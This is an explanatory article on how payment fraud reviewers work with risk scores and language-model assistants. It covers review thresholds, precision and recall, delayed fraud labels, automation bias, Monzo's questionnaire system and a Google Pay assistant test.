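# Human reviewers and language-model assistants in payment fraud review: effects on accuracy, speed and the catching of errors

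## How does a payment end up in front of a human reviewer?

In payment fraud review, people employed by banks, card processors and online merchants decide, case by case, whether to allow payments that an automatic system could not decide on. These reviewers, whom many firms call fraud analysts, look at who is paying, from which device, for what and to whom, and then approve the payment, block it or pass it to a senior colleague. Since about 2024, payment companies have also given them large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, which gather evidence on a case, write out reasons and sometimes recommend a decision. How much the models help depends partly on which payments reach a reviewer and on whether anyone learns that the reviewer got one wrong.

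### From score to queue

A payment first receives a risk score from a predictive model trained on past payments, which is a different kind of system from a language model. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk from about 2018 on fraud detection at the payment company Stripe, gives examples of such a model's inputs: whether the country of the buyer's internet address matches the country that issued the card, whether that address belongs to an anonymising service, and how many times the card has failed in the past day. By 2023, according to Stripe's *How we built it*, the company's system assessed more than 1,000 characteristics of each payment in under 100 milliseconds.

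Firms usually turn the score into a decision with two thresholds, and rarely with just one. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. The system approves every payment that scores at or below the lower threshold, blocks every payment at or above the upper one, and sends those in between, the range called the review band, to a person.

Real thresholds are usually secret, but *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) gives those of a large, unnamed online merchant. The merchant's model scores payments from 0 to 1000. Payments scoring under 500 (82.1%) are automatically approved, and those scoring 617 or more (3.2%) are automatically refused. The remaining 14.7% go to human reviewers, and about 15% of those are fraudulent.

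Per 10,000 payments, then, the system approves 8,210 and refuses 320 without anyone looking. Reviewers get the other 1,470, of which about 220 are frauds and 1,250 are honest. (The merchant also sends some payments to review under special rules of its own, and this count leaves them out.)

A fraud rate of 15% is far higher than in ordinary traffic, where Stripe put fraud at roughly 1 in 1,000 payments. Even so, about six of every seven payments that this merchant's reviewers open are legitimate. The model is also least useful on the payments they review. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), a study with the same merchant, describes this band as the payments about which the model is more uncertain.

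Each business decides how wide the band is, and some have no band. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* describes scores from 0 to 99, with "elevated" risk starting at 65 and "high" risk at 75. By default, Stripe blocks high-risk payments and allows elevated ones. A merchant who wants people to review elevated payments has to set up a review queue, which only some plans include.

### The reviewer's three choices

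At the merchant that Amarasinghe and colleagues studied, the reviewer sees the payment's billing and shipping addresses, the items, the location of the internet address, the browser and device, and the history of the card or account. The reviewer can approve the payment, decline it, or escalate it to a more senior analyst, who does further research or contacts the customer directly. Escalation is much more likely to lead to the right decision but takes far more time. In their calculations, Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that the senior analyst is always right and takes ten minutes.

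They also estimated the cost of each kind of mistake, after consulting the analysts. Approving a fraud costs three times the value of the payment, since the merchant loses the goods, pays a surcharge, and risks card-processor penalties and further fraud. Declining an honest payment costs about 0.8 times its value: 0.5 for an even chance of losing the sale, and 0.3 for a one-in-ten chance of losing the customer's later business. These are rough weights for one merchant. Under them, declining is cheaper only when 3p is greater than 0.8(1 − p), where p is the probability of fraud, which means when p is above about 21%. The average payment in the band has a 15% probability of fraud, so a reviewer who finds nothing either way should approve the payment.

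Elsewhere the reviewer's choices differ slightly, because the money may already have moved. According to Stripe's *Review payments*, payments in its queue have typically gone through before anyone reviews them, so declining one means refunding it. If the reviewer also reports fraud, the card and email address go on a block list. PayPal gives merchants 30 days to approve or reject a pending payment. A transfer through Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, settles in seconds and the paying bank cannot reverse it, so review has to happen first. According to *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026), the bank may hold a suspicious transfer for up to 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. If nobody has decided by then, the transfer settles, so an overloaded review team lets through suspicious transfers it hasn't had time to check.

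### Fraud with and without the account holder's consent

The evidence a reviewer can find depends on the type of fraud. In unauthorised fraud, a third party makes the payment without the account holder's permission, for example with stolen card details. In authorised fraud, a fraudster posing as a genuine payee tricks the account holder into sending the money. The industry calls this authorised push payment fraud, and most people would call it a scam.

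UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade body for British banks, counted 3.81 million cases of unauthorised fraud in 2025, with losses of £703.4 million, and 248,070 cases of authorised fraud, with losses of £576.4 million. Authorised fraud made up 6% of cases but 45% of losses, averaging about £2,300 a case compared with £184 for unauthorised fraud. British banks have a direct interest in catching authorised fraud because the Payment Systems Regulator made reimbursement of victims mandatory, within certain limits, in October 2024.

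Catching it is harder, though. The signals in Manapat's list are all signs that someone other than the cardholder is using the card. In a scam, the cardholder makes the payment, on their usual phone and from home, and will pass any identity check because their identity is genuine. The scammer deceived them in a chat or a phone call that the bank never saw.

Some evidence of fraud remains on the recipient's side. Before a Pix transfer, for instance, the paying bank can see how old the receiving account is and whether other institutions have marked it for fraud. UK Finance points out that investment scams often start with small payments that may not appear unusual, which makes the larger ones that follow harder to detect. Warnings have little effect when the victim trusts the payee.

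One response to a suspicious payment is to question the customer, as Monzo's *Combining generative AI and predictive modelling to fight financial crime* describes. Predictive models at the British bank score every transaction for risk, and if the score is high, the bank interrupts the payment with a short questionnaire. A language model turns the customer's answers and any supporting documents into structured signals, and another predictive model then reassesses the risk. Human investigators review the cases that still need a closer look. They can judge the customer's explanation as well as data such as mismatched addresses.

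The boundary between the two types is not always clear. Criminals now commonly persuade cardholders to give up one-time passcodes and then make the payment themselves. UK Finance classes this as unauthorised fraud, although the criminal relies mainly on persuasion.

### Precision, recall and the fraud rate

Three measures describe how well a reviewer or a model tells fraud from honest payments. Recall is the share of fraudulent payments that the reviewer declines. The false positive rate is the share of honest payments that the reviewer declines. Precision is the share of declined payments that are fraudulent.

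Recall and the false positive rate each concern only one group of payments, the fraudulent or the honest. Precision mixes the two, so it depends on how common fraud is among the cases. Take N cases with a fraud rate p, a recall R and a false positive rate F. The reviewer declines pRN frauds and (1 − p)FN honest payments. Divide the frauds by the total and N cancels:

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

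As an invented example, suppose a reviewer catches half of all frauds and wrongly declines a tenth of honest payments. Here are that reviewer's results on 10,000 cases at three fraud rates.

| Fraud rate | Frauds declined | Honest payments declined | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,500 | 500 | 83% |
| 15% | 750 | 850 | 47% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 999 | 0.5% |

The reviewer's skill is the same in every row, so a precision figure means very little without the fraud rate. A sample that is half fraud makes any reviewer's precision look higher than it would at a lower fraud rate. Jesus and colleagues used such a sample in the earlier of two experiments at this merchant.

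The formula also limits automatic blocking. In 2023 Stripe reported that its system wrongly blocked 0.1% of legitimate payments. If 1 in 1,000 payments is fraudulent, a system with that false positive rate would have a precision of only about 50% even if it caught every fraud, because it would block about one legitimate payment for each fraudulent one.

Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is an even worse guide. A reviewer at the merchant could approve every payment in the band without reading any and still be right 85% of the time.

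### Labels that come late or never

Calculating any of these measures requires knowing which payments were really fraudulent. Fraud modellers call this information a payment's label, and it usually arrives when a cardholder reads a statement and disputes a charge. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) found that the issuer in a real card system had blocked only 1% of the affected cards within an hour of the first fraud, and took a week to ten days to block a large majority. Some cases take much longer. Manapat recommended waiting 60 days before using payments to train a model, and Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, reports that payment firms commonly wait 120 days or more before they evaluate one. Even 120 days is short for scams, since victims of investment and romance fraud sometimes take years to realise what happened.

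Solozobov calls the gap between decision and label the blind period. During it, a firm can monitor whether incoming payments look different from earlier ones, but this is a poor substitute for labels. In Solozobov's tests on about 590,000 card transactions, such monitoring reliably detected changes in what payments looked like. It missed changes in which payments were fraudulent when their appearance stayed the same, which is the kind of change a competent fraudster tries to produce. Deng proved that, for automatic decisions, the same records are consistent with a current error rate of either zero or 100% unless the firm makes some assumption about the labels still to come.

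A declined payment may never get a label, because a cardholder can't dispute a payment that didn't happen. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes a similar problem with new bank accounts, where a bank that blocks an application can never confirm whether the applicant was a fraudster. Approved cases eventually get a label, because they either turn into fraud or don't.

This makes the record of human reviewers' mistakes lopsided. If a reviewer approves a fraudulent payment, there will probably be a dispute linked to that decision, but an honest payment that the reviewer declines stays on file as a prevented fraud unless the customer complains. The firm can't calculate the reviewer's precision or recall, because it doesn't know how many of the declined payments were fraudulent. If it then trains its next model on the declined payments as examples of fraud, the reviewer's mistakes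 carry over into the model.

The known remedy is to let some of the suspicious payments through on purpose. Manapat worked an example with made-up numbers. Out of a million payments, 100,000 score above the blocking threshold, and the firm lets a random 5% of those (5,000) through. If 4,000 of them turn out to be fraud, the precision of blocking is 80%. Each payment let through represents 20 above the threshold, so about 80,000 of the payments above it are fraud. If there are also 10,000 known frauds below the threshold, recall is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%.

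A platform could also approve a random sample of the payments its reviewers want to decline, but it would have to pay for real frauds to measure its reviewers' accuracy. Stripe runs a version of this test for its models. It alters the reported risk score for a small subset of payments to measure false positives and recall, so a reviewer who relies on the score may occasionally be using one that Stripe has changed. Researchers mostly use a cheaper method, which is to have analysts judge old payments that are already labelled. This works, but only for payments that someone was able to label.

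### Automation bias

Showing a reviewer a score or a written recommendation makes another kind of mistake possible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. The psychological literature divides the resulting errors into two types, and *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring decisions, quotes the standard definition. A person makes a commission error by following an automated aid when its advice is wrong, and an omission error by failing to notice a problem because the aid did not flag it.

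In payment review, a commission error might look like this: the assistant labels a romance scam "not scam", and the reviewer, who has the customer's odd account of the payment on the same screen, approves it. For an omission error, imagine that the assistant's summary of a case leaves out a change of delivery address made an hour before the purchase. Nothing in the summary is false. The reviewer reads it, finds no cause for concern and never opens the account history. (A payment that scores 499 at the merchant never reaches a reviewer at all, so missing that one is a fault of the thresholds.)

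Researchers have measured both kinds of error in medicine. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants prescribed drugs with software alerts, some of them deliberately wrong. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. When the software gave no alert about a dangerous prescription, participants missed 28.7% more errors than participants without the software. Omission errors were somewhat more common than commission errors, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the three conditions. A drug alert is much simpler than a language model's written case for approving a payment, so the effects may be larger or smaller in fraud review.

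## What jobs are language models given in fraud review?

How much harm a language model's mistake can do depends on how the firm uses the model's output. A reviewer may catch a bad summary, but if the model approves payments by itself, nobody may check a bad approval until the cardholder disputes it. Gabani's (2026) survey, *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, therefore sorts published work on these systems into seven roles for the model: feature extractor, explanation generator, retrieval interface, reviewer assistant, escalation component, agent and classifier.

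Gabani also recorded where in the process the model is used. Of 32 papers on fraud and content moderation, 19 fit one of four patterns, which differ mainly in how much the model decides before a person sees the case.

| Placement pattern | Papers | What the model does | What a reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval-grounded support | 3 | Summarises or interprets records that a search has found | The records, with a summary or a recommendation |
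| Multi-step investigation | 3 | Gathers evidence over several steps | A case file or a draft report |
| Hybrid escalation | 3 | Judges cases that a faster system can't settle, or helps choose which go to people | The cases that are left, sometimes with the model's assessment |
| Bounded automation | 10 | Scores or classifies cases directly | A score, or nothing if the decision is automatic |

The table counts papers, not working systems. Most of the fraud papers report tests of a model on stored data, and very few cover card fraud at banks. Bounded automation may have the most papers simply because a classifier is the easiest of these systems to test without a bank's cooperation.

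### From extracting facts to deciding alone

The job with the least authority is turning text into data for other systems to use. *CASE* (Jaipuria, Gatto and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot on Google Pay in India that interviews people who report a scam. Another model then uses the transcript to fill in fields for whether the user was scammed, the type of scam, the app the scammer first used, and a short summary. Risk models use the fields in bulk, and human reviewers can read them when they investigate a complex case.

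The model makes mistakes fairly often even at this job. On 3,000 live conversations, it agreed with human reviewers 83.8% of the time on whether there was a scam and 75.1% of the time on the type of scam. A reviewer who relies only on the fields can't spot those errors.

A language model has slightly more influence when it explains a score. A predictive model rates the payment, and the language model turns the inputs that moved the score most into a paragraph, which the reviewer reads next to the score. *SHERLOCK* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that an older system at the Chinese retailer JD.com did this without a language model, by filling in text templates with the top-ranked inputs. A language model can connect the facts in ways a template can't, but it can also give reasons that had nothing to do with the score.

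A model that gathers evidence controls what the reviewer sees. Gabani's examples include the FAA Framework, an agent that takes about seven steps to investigate a credit card case. Another is the system that Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues built for money-laundering cases (*Co-Investigator AI*, 2025), in which American banks must file a written report on suspicious activity. Tree-based models first identify crimes the case might involve. A planning agent then starts specialised agents to look for signs of those crimes, such as unusual payment volumes or risky countries, and another agent drafts the report. After an automatic check against the reporting rules, the investigator corrects and finishes the draft.

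Naik and colleagues chose this elaborate design because simply giving a language model the case data had worked badly. On complicated cases, the model invented transactions and contacts between people, even with instructions not to add anything. Checking and correcting the draft then took investigators as much time as the model had saved.

When the model recommends a verdict, the reviewer sees a proposed answer as well as the evidence. JD.com's newer system labels a case benign or malicious and lists the risk factors behind the label. It makes a first assessment, then looks up innocent explanations in a database that the company's experts helped to build. Lu and colleagues illustrate the need for the database with 20 delivery orders from one restaurant that shared an internet address. A language model without the database concluded that bots had placed the orders, but the experts knew that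 orders from a campus or an office building often look like this.

Past cases help in a similar way. Tan, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs*, took the ten most informative features of each payment, found the 20 most similar past payments, and put those in the prompt along with whether each was fraudulent. The model gave a risk rating from 1 to 5 and a written reason. Adding the past cases raised the F1 scores of the language model Qwen3-14B on four public datasets from between 0 and 0.14 to between 0.11 and 0.62. (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.) *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) found a similar effect on money-laundering alerts, where retrieved evidence raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.59. A recommendation from a model given only the payment itself is therefore worth very little, and a reviewer needs to know whether the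 model was also given past cases.

An escalation component has a different role because it determines who judges each case. One moderation system in Gabani's survey uses signs of a language model's uncertainty to predict which of the model's answers a person should check. Reviewers never see the cases that the component doesn't escalate, so they can't catch mistakes the model makes with little sign of uncertainty.

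In the most automated systems, the model decides alone. Some research systems, such as the one in *Reinforcement Learning of Large Language Models for Interpretable Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2026), write out their reasons so an analyst can read them afterwards. Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *SR-Fraud*, tested a system that gives only a rating. A conventional model would screen payments first and pass the risky or ambiguous ones to a language model, which rates each from 1 to 5. A rating of 4 or 5 blocks the payment before it settles, unless a stored rule overrides it. People handle the disputes and can check the new rules that the system proposes each week, but they would review a rule for blocking a certain kind of payment without having seen the payments it would block.

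Letting an agent decide most fraud cases may still be unsafe even if a few go to people. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) tested an agent on 60 fraud cases, and it got 39 right. The researchers then added a rule that sent a case to a person if the agent disagreed with a confident classifier or asked for help. The rule escalated two cases, both of which the agent had got wrong. Of the 58 cases still decided automatically, 19 (about a third) were wrong. The researchers wrote the rule after seeing where the agent had failed, so it would probably do worse on new cases.

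### Why a language model seldom scores every payment

Most designs run a conventional model on every payment and a language model on only a few. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Transforming fraud detection with generative AI* likewise describes generative AI as an addition to rules and predictive models. The usual reasons for limiting the language model's use are speed, cost and calibration. None of the 18 fraud papers in Gabani's survey gave a clear time or cost per decision, but some later work does.

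Some uses of a language model are ruled out because it responds too slowly. In Tan and colleagues' tests, a conventional model took less than a tenth of a second. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 took a median of 1.3 seconds when it gave only a rating, and 47 seconds when it reasoned step by step first. Abolfadl (2026) explains in *KONTOGRAPH* that European law requires banks to complete instant euro transfers within ten seconds. That could leave enough time for a rating without the reasoning. A reviewer who will spend several minutes on a case can wait for the slower version.

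The cost of using a language model depends on who runs it. Each rating from Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost 1.8 cents, nearly all of it for reading the payment and the customer's history. For the merchant that Amarasinghe and colleagues studied, rating all 10,000 payments would cost about $182, and rating only the 1,470 in the review band would cost about $27. But Tan and colleagues also trained a much smaller model on past fraud cases and got similar detection results. It ran on a single rented processor for $34 a day, or about a third of a cent per call at 10,000 calls a day. Cost is therefore a fairly weak reason for a large platform not to use a language model.

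When Tan and colleagues set each system to block the same number of payments, their full system caught more fraud than a conventional model trained once, but its lead over one retrained every month was too small to rule out chance. A firm might get much of the benefit by retraining its existing model.

These systems can be very selective about what reaches the language model. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a computer security experiment in which lightweight detectors reduced 422,509 events a day to 85 alerts for the model, about one for every 5,000 events.

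Calibration is a subtler problem. A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often fraud occurs, so that 80% of the payments it rates at 80% risk are fraudulent. A model can rank payments in the right order and still be badly calibrated, for example if every probability it gives is three times what it should be.

This matters because firms set their thresholds by the cost of each kind of mistake. For the merchant in Amarasinghe and colleagues' paper, approving a fraud costs three times the payment's value, and declining an honest payment costs 0.8 times. Suppose a model gives a group of payments a 30% risk of fraud when only 10% are fraudulent. At 30%, declining has an expected cost of 0.56 times the payment's value, against 0.90 for approving, so the merchant would decline the whole group. At the true rate of 10%, declining costs 0.72 and approving costs 0.30, so the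 merchant would lose more than twice as much as if it had approved them all.

*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that, across a range of prediction tasks, language models often ranked cases well but gave risk scores on the wrong scale. Monzo's engineers similarly found that a language model's ratings of low, medium or high risk broadly matched the outcomes, but that it was hard to get anything more precise.

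Language models don't always have this weakness. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), they estimated how often AI agents would succeed at cybersecurity tasks, and their estimates were off by only 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points on the paper's calibration measure. They had the results of similar agents, which made the task much easier than judging a stranger's payment.

Asking a model for a rating from 1 to 5 avoids false precision but leaves few places to put a threshold. In one system that Tan and colleagues used for comparison, blocking every payment rated 4 or 5 stopped 14.8% of payments, and blocking only those rated 5 stopped 4.3%. No threshold would let a firm block 8%. Firms can also correct a model's probabilities by comparing them with known outcomes, but this is slow in fraud because labels arrive late or not at all.

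### How Monzo uses a language model without letting it decide

Monzo's answer is to let the language model read and leave the probabilities to other models. The bank runs this system, which it calls the Fraud Prevent agent, on live payments. It works in six steps:

1. Several predictive models check every transaction, and the bank combines their results into one probability of fraud.
2. If the risk is high, the bank interrupts the payment and asks the customer to fill in a short questionnaire. The customer can add evidence, such as an invoice, a screenshot of a chat or a voice note.
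3. A language model that can reason over text, images and sound reviews this material alongside what the bank knows about the customer, the payment and the recipient.
4. The language model rates specific features of the customer's account, such as whether the story holds together, whether the evidence is relevant and what is missing. A separate predictive model uses these features, with others from the questionnaire, to calculate a new probability of fraud.
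5. A further model combines the new probability with the original one.
6. Depending on the result, the payment goes ahead or a human investigator looks into it.

Monzo doesn't publish the formula for step 5. One common method converts each probability p to its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and takes a weighted sum, with weights learned from past cases. Suppose the estimated probability of fraud is 30% based on the transaction and 5% based on the questionnaire. If both weights are one half, the combined probability is about 13%. The customer's explanation has lowered the estimated risk considerably, but it is still higher than the estimate from the questionnaire alone.

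This arrangement avoids most of the calibration problem. If the language model always rates stories as more coherent than they are, the predictive model in step 4 can learn from past cases how much weight to give those ratings. The predictive model can't correct for a detail that the language model missed, or for a convincing lie. Scam victims sometimes give false answers because the scammer has told them what to say.

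Before Monzo had this system, an investigator had to read the customer's answers, sometimes hours later. The automatic process takes under ten seconds. Monzo reports that the system increased both the number and the value of authorised frauds it prevents by over 20%, while sending fewer legitimate payments to investigators. Catching more fraud usually means stopping more legitimate payments, so the two results together suggest that the customers' answers contain useful information and that the system can use it.

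It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the language model. Monzo describes no comparison group, such as a random set of customers who stayed on the old process, and doesn't say what period it compared. A change in the scams or in the bank's thresholds could account for part of the increase. Monzo also gives no baseline for the 20%, which could mean a rise from stopping 10% of authorised fraud to stopping 12%, or from 75% to 90%. It gives no figures for how accurate its investigators are, with the new system or before it, or for how many honest customers they turn away.

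The bank has since started using three more agents of this kind. One handles requests to raise a payment limit, and two process reports from customers who think they have been defrauded.

### How the reviewers' cases change

When software settles some of the cases, those left for people no longer represent the original queue. Retrieval-grounded support has little effect on the mix of cases, because reviewers get the same ones with more material attached. The same is true of multi-step investigation, unless the agent can also close cases. Hybrid escalation leaves reviewers with a harder mix, because the cases that software can settle are mostly easy. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, present this as the goal in content moderation, with automation taking the easy cases and people spending their effort on those that need judgement.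 Bounded automation changes the mix most and may leave people with only disputes and spot checks.

Monzo's system also affects which payments reach investigators, although its language model makes no decisions. If a good explanation lowers the combined probability of fraud enough, the payment goes through without an investigator seeing it. Investigators see only the payments where the explanation was poor or the other signs of fraud were strong.

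In the computer-security experiment, the language model dismissed about 60 of the 85 alerts it received each day. Another 21 severe alerts bypassed the model and went to the analysts. In total, analysts saw 42 to 47 alerts a day, of which only two or three were false alarms.

Average handling times from before and after such a change aren't comparable. Suppose a team gets 100 cases a day, of which 60 are easy and take 4 minutes each, and 40 are hard and take 15. The average is 8.4 minutes. If software then settles 50 of the easy cases, the team has 10 easy and 40 hard cases left, and the average rises to 12.8 minutes, although no case takes longer. If the firm also introduces an assistant that makes every case 20% quicker, the average falls only to 10.2 minutes. A manager who looked only at the average would conclude that the assistant had slowed people down, even though the team's total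 work had fallen from 840 minutes a day to 512.

Removing easy cases can also change what a reviewer should do when the evidence is unclear. At Amarasinghe and colleagues' merchant, a reviewer who finds nothing either way should approve, because only about 220 of the 1,470 payments in the review band (15%) are fraudulent, and declining becomes cheaper only above 21%. Suppose a language model correctly clears 700 of the honest payments. The 220 frauds are then among 770 payments, a rate of 29%, so the same reviewer should decline. Nothing on the screen would show that the rate had changed, and an experienced reviewer who kept approving doubtful payments out of habit would be making the more expensive choice.

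The number of payments sent for review can change even when nobody intends it to. Abolfadl converted a fraud model to a different file format and tested both versions on 303,129 simulated payments. The scores changed by less than one ten-millionth on average, but many payments were so close to the threshold that the number of alerts rose by 12%. Reviewers would have had more alerts to check even though the amount of fraud was the same.

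When JD.com introduced its assistant, it randomly sent 80% of live cases to reviewers who had the language model's analysis and 20% to reviewers who had the old template text. Random assignment is the cleanest way to compare the two because both groups should get about the same share of hard cases.

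## What did Google Pay's assistant do, and what did its test show?

Google published a test of a similar assistant before JD.com reported its own, but Google's test had no random assignment and no group of reviewers working unaided. Dahiphale, Madiraju and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Trust and Safety in Digital Payments*, describe two systems they built on Google's Gemini language models for Google Pay in India. One is a classifier that labels payments as scams or not. The other is an assistant that gives reviewers the arguments for and against fraud, followed by a verdict. The headline figure, 93.33% accuracy, is for the assistant and comes from a few dozen payments at most.

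The payments run over India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI), an instant payment system that handled 24.72 billion transactions in November 2026, according to IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026). Google Pay processed about a third of UPI payments when the paper came out. Google Pay's existing models sent uncertain cases to reviewers, and the researchers wanted the language models to help with those cases.

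### How the classifier worked

The researchers gave the classifier the 20 most useful pieces of data about each payment. These covered the order (such as the amount and any memo), the past behaviour of the payer and the recipient, and outside signals such as spam reports.

Because language models work on text, the researchers turned numbers into words. They ranked each value against the values in the training data and replaced it with one of five labels, from "very low" to "very high". They labelled missing values "unknown". The labels are easy to read but lose detail. If each label covers a fifth of payments, every value in the top fifth is "very high", whether it is slightly above the cut-off or a hundred times the cut-off.

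In each prompt, the researchers explained Google Pay, common scams and the meaning of each piece of data, then asked the model for a label and a short explanation. They used these prompts for both few-shot prompting and fine-tuning. Few-shot prompting adds a handful of labelled examples to the prompt and leaves the model's internal settings unchanged. Fine-tuning changes those settings by training the model on a large set of labelled payments, here between 100,000 and 4 million. The researchers then varied the set-up to see what mattered, but described the results without giving figures.

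| What the researchers varied | What happened |
|---|---|
| Numbers in the prompt, raw or as word labels | Raw numbers were crucial; the value of the labels was unclear |
| Amount of training data | Large gains up to 1 million payments, little more at 4 million |
| Age of training data (April–May or July–August, tested on November) | Similar performance |
| Size of model (the small Gemini Nano instead of Gemini Flash) | Slightly worse at first, comparable after longer training |
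| Most of the text in the prompt removed, except the order memo | Precision and recall largely unchanged |

Some of these results are encouraging for a payment company, because a small model is cheaper to run and a classifier that still works on payments made three to six months after its training data doesn't need constant retraining. But the result for raw numbers suggests that the word labels may have been unnecessary.

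Dahiphale and colleagues call the classifier's ability to analyse text a significant advantage, but the last row of the table shows that it did about as well with most of the text removed. This doesn't quite refute them, because they left in the memo, where a payer or a scammer can write freely, and all the benefit of reading text may have come from there. They would have had to remove the memo as well to find out. Recall was 89.6% on payments with a memo or order text, against 85.65% overall, but it was about as high on merchant payments and on high-value ones, so the memo may not be the reason for the higher recall.

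The classifier may have had little useful text to read, because scammers usually persuade their victims outside the payment app. Most of what it received was the kind of data that conventional models already use. Monzo's language model, by contrast, can use customers' own explanations. The researchers didn't compare their classifier with Google Pay's existing models on the same payments, so it isn't clear that the language model added anything.

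### Seven false alarms in every ten flags

Overall, the classifier had a recall of 85.65% and a precision of 30.21%. In places the researchers describe its recall more generously, as above 88% in every category they evaluated or consistently above 90%. Recall was above 88% for each of the four kinds of payment they examined separately, but not for payments as a whole. Of the four, only payments started through an app had a recall above 90%.

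For reviewers, the precision matters more. Of every 1,000 payments the classifier flags, about 302 are scams and 698 are legitimate, so a reviewer who agreed with every flag would be wrong about seven times in ten. The classifier also misses about 51 scams for every 302 it catches.

Dahiphale and colleagues accept this trade-off deliberately because, they argue, a missed scam usually costs much more than an unnecessary check, and human experts can clear the false alarms later. That is reasonable if the experts have time to check properly. But the researchers also aimed to reduce the reviewers' workload, and a classifier this imprecise can do so only if the queue it replaces has an even larger share of honest payments. At the online merchant that Amarasinghe and colleagues studied, for instance, 85% of the payments in the review band were honest, so a queue in which 70% were honest would be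 an improvement.

The precision figure is also hard to apply elsewhere, because precision depends on the fraud rate and the paper doesn't give one for the test set. The researchers write that they split their data to keep a balanced representation of scams and honest payments, but this can't mean half of each. If half the test set were scams, a classifier with this recall would have a precision of at least 46% even if it wrongly flagged every honest payment, and the reported precision is lower than that.

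The share of scams in the test set could have been different, and the classifier's implied false positive rate depends heavily on it. Rearranging the precision formula with the reported precision and recall gives a false positive rate of about 1.98 × p / (1 − p), where p is that share.

| Share of scams in the test set | Share of honest payments wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| 50% | Impossible (198%) |
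| 15% | 35% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 2% |
| 0.001% | 0.002% |

At 15%, the classifier would be mediocre, flagging more than a third of honest payments. At 0.001% it would be astonishingly good.

That lowest rate is close to the rate of reported fraud on UPI. The Ministry of Finance's *Rise in Cybercrimes and Fraud linked to UPI* (2025) lists 1.34 million incidents in the financial year 2023–24. UPI processed 131 billion payments that year, according to Business Standard, so about 1 in 98,000 led to a report of fraud. (The true rate is higher, since some victims never report.)

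The test set almost certainly contained a much larger share of scams than 1 in 98,000. At that rate, a random sample of 100,000 payments would include about one scam, and even 4 million would include only about 41, very few to train a classifier on. The researchers probably added extra scams or took their data from payments that already looked risky. They used a stratified split, which keeps the same mix in the training and test sets.

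If 5% of the test payments were scams, the classifier would wrongly flag about 10% of honest payments. On ordinary UPI traffic, only about 1 flag in 12,000 would then be a fraud that somebody later reported. If Google Pay used the classifier only on payments that other models had already marked as suspicious, its precision could be much closer to 30%. A reviewer's experience of the classifier would therefore depend almost entirely on which payments it screened.

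### Reasons for and against fraud

For the assistant, the researchers used a larger model, Gemini Ultra. Its prompt starts with background: the ways a payment can begin, such as scanning a QR code or answering a payment request; the known types of scam, such as impersonation and phishing; and a list of warning signs in order of priority. It then tells the model to act as a manual reviewer and to write its answer in a fixed order:

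1. every feature of the payment that suggests fraud
2. every feature that suggests the payment is legitimate
3. a comparison of the two, ending in a verdict
4. the probable type of scam

Two worked examples follow, and then the payment itself.

The researchers found that the assistant's results changed with the order of the warning signs, and were best when the most important ones came first. Results also improved substantially when the researchers turned numbers into words and explained what the numbers meant. The classifier had depended on raw numbers, so the best format for one system may not suit another, even with data from the same platform. Reviewers need to know that the assistant's verdict can depend on the layout of a prompt they never see.

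Asking the model to argue both sides makes it easier for a reviewer to disagree with its verdict, since the opposing case is already on the screen. But the model then has to look for signs of both fraud and innocence in every payment, so an ordinary transfer to a relative could reach the reviewer with a paragraph of suspicions, and an obvious scam with a paragraph of innocent explanations. The test didn't measure whether seeing both sides made reviewers less likely to accept a wrong verdict.

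Dahiphale and colleagues also saw a practical advantage. When scammers change their methods, Google could update one prompt instead of sending new guidelines to hundreds or thousands of reviewers in different places, and reviewers could rely on the model to keep up with policy. This would be quicker, but a mistake in the prompt would affect every reviewer at once, and those who had learned the current guidelines from the assistant would find the mistake harder to notice.

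### The test on about 40 payments

In the test, experienced scam reviewers looked at scams and honest payments alongside the assistant's output and judged whether its explanations were accurate, relevant and helpful. The detailed results cover about 40 payments and more than 300 reasons. The researchers gave the assistant 12 data fields for each payment and compared its reasons with high-quality notes written by human reviewers.

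| Outcome | Share of reasons | Number if there were exactly 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the reviewers' notes | 57% | 171 |
| Valid, but not in the notes | 32% | 96 |
| Incorrect | 6% | 18 |
| In the notes, but the assistant missed it | 4% | 12 |
| Irrelevant or nonsensical | Under 1% | Under 3 |

The researchers add the first two rows to get a reasoning accuracy of 89%. That slightly understates how well the assistant did, because the total includes reasons it missed. About 93% of the reasons it wrote were valid, and it found about 93% of the reasons in the reviewers' notes.

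The remaining 7% of reasons were wrong or irrelevant. At seven or eight reasons per payment, a reviewer would see roughly one of these for every two payments. Some would be harmless, but others might concern the one fact that should have decided the case, and the results don't separate the two.

Program managers from Google's trust and safety teams then rated the quality of the reasons. They rated 38% excellent, 41% acceptable, and the rest, about one in five, worse than acceptable. Fewer reasons than that were wrong, so some of the poorly rated ones were presumably true but unclear or unhelpful.

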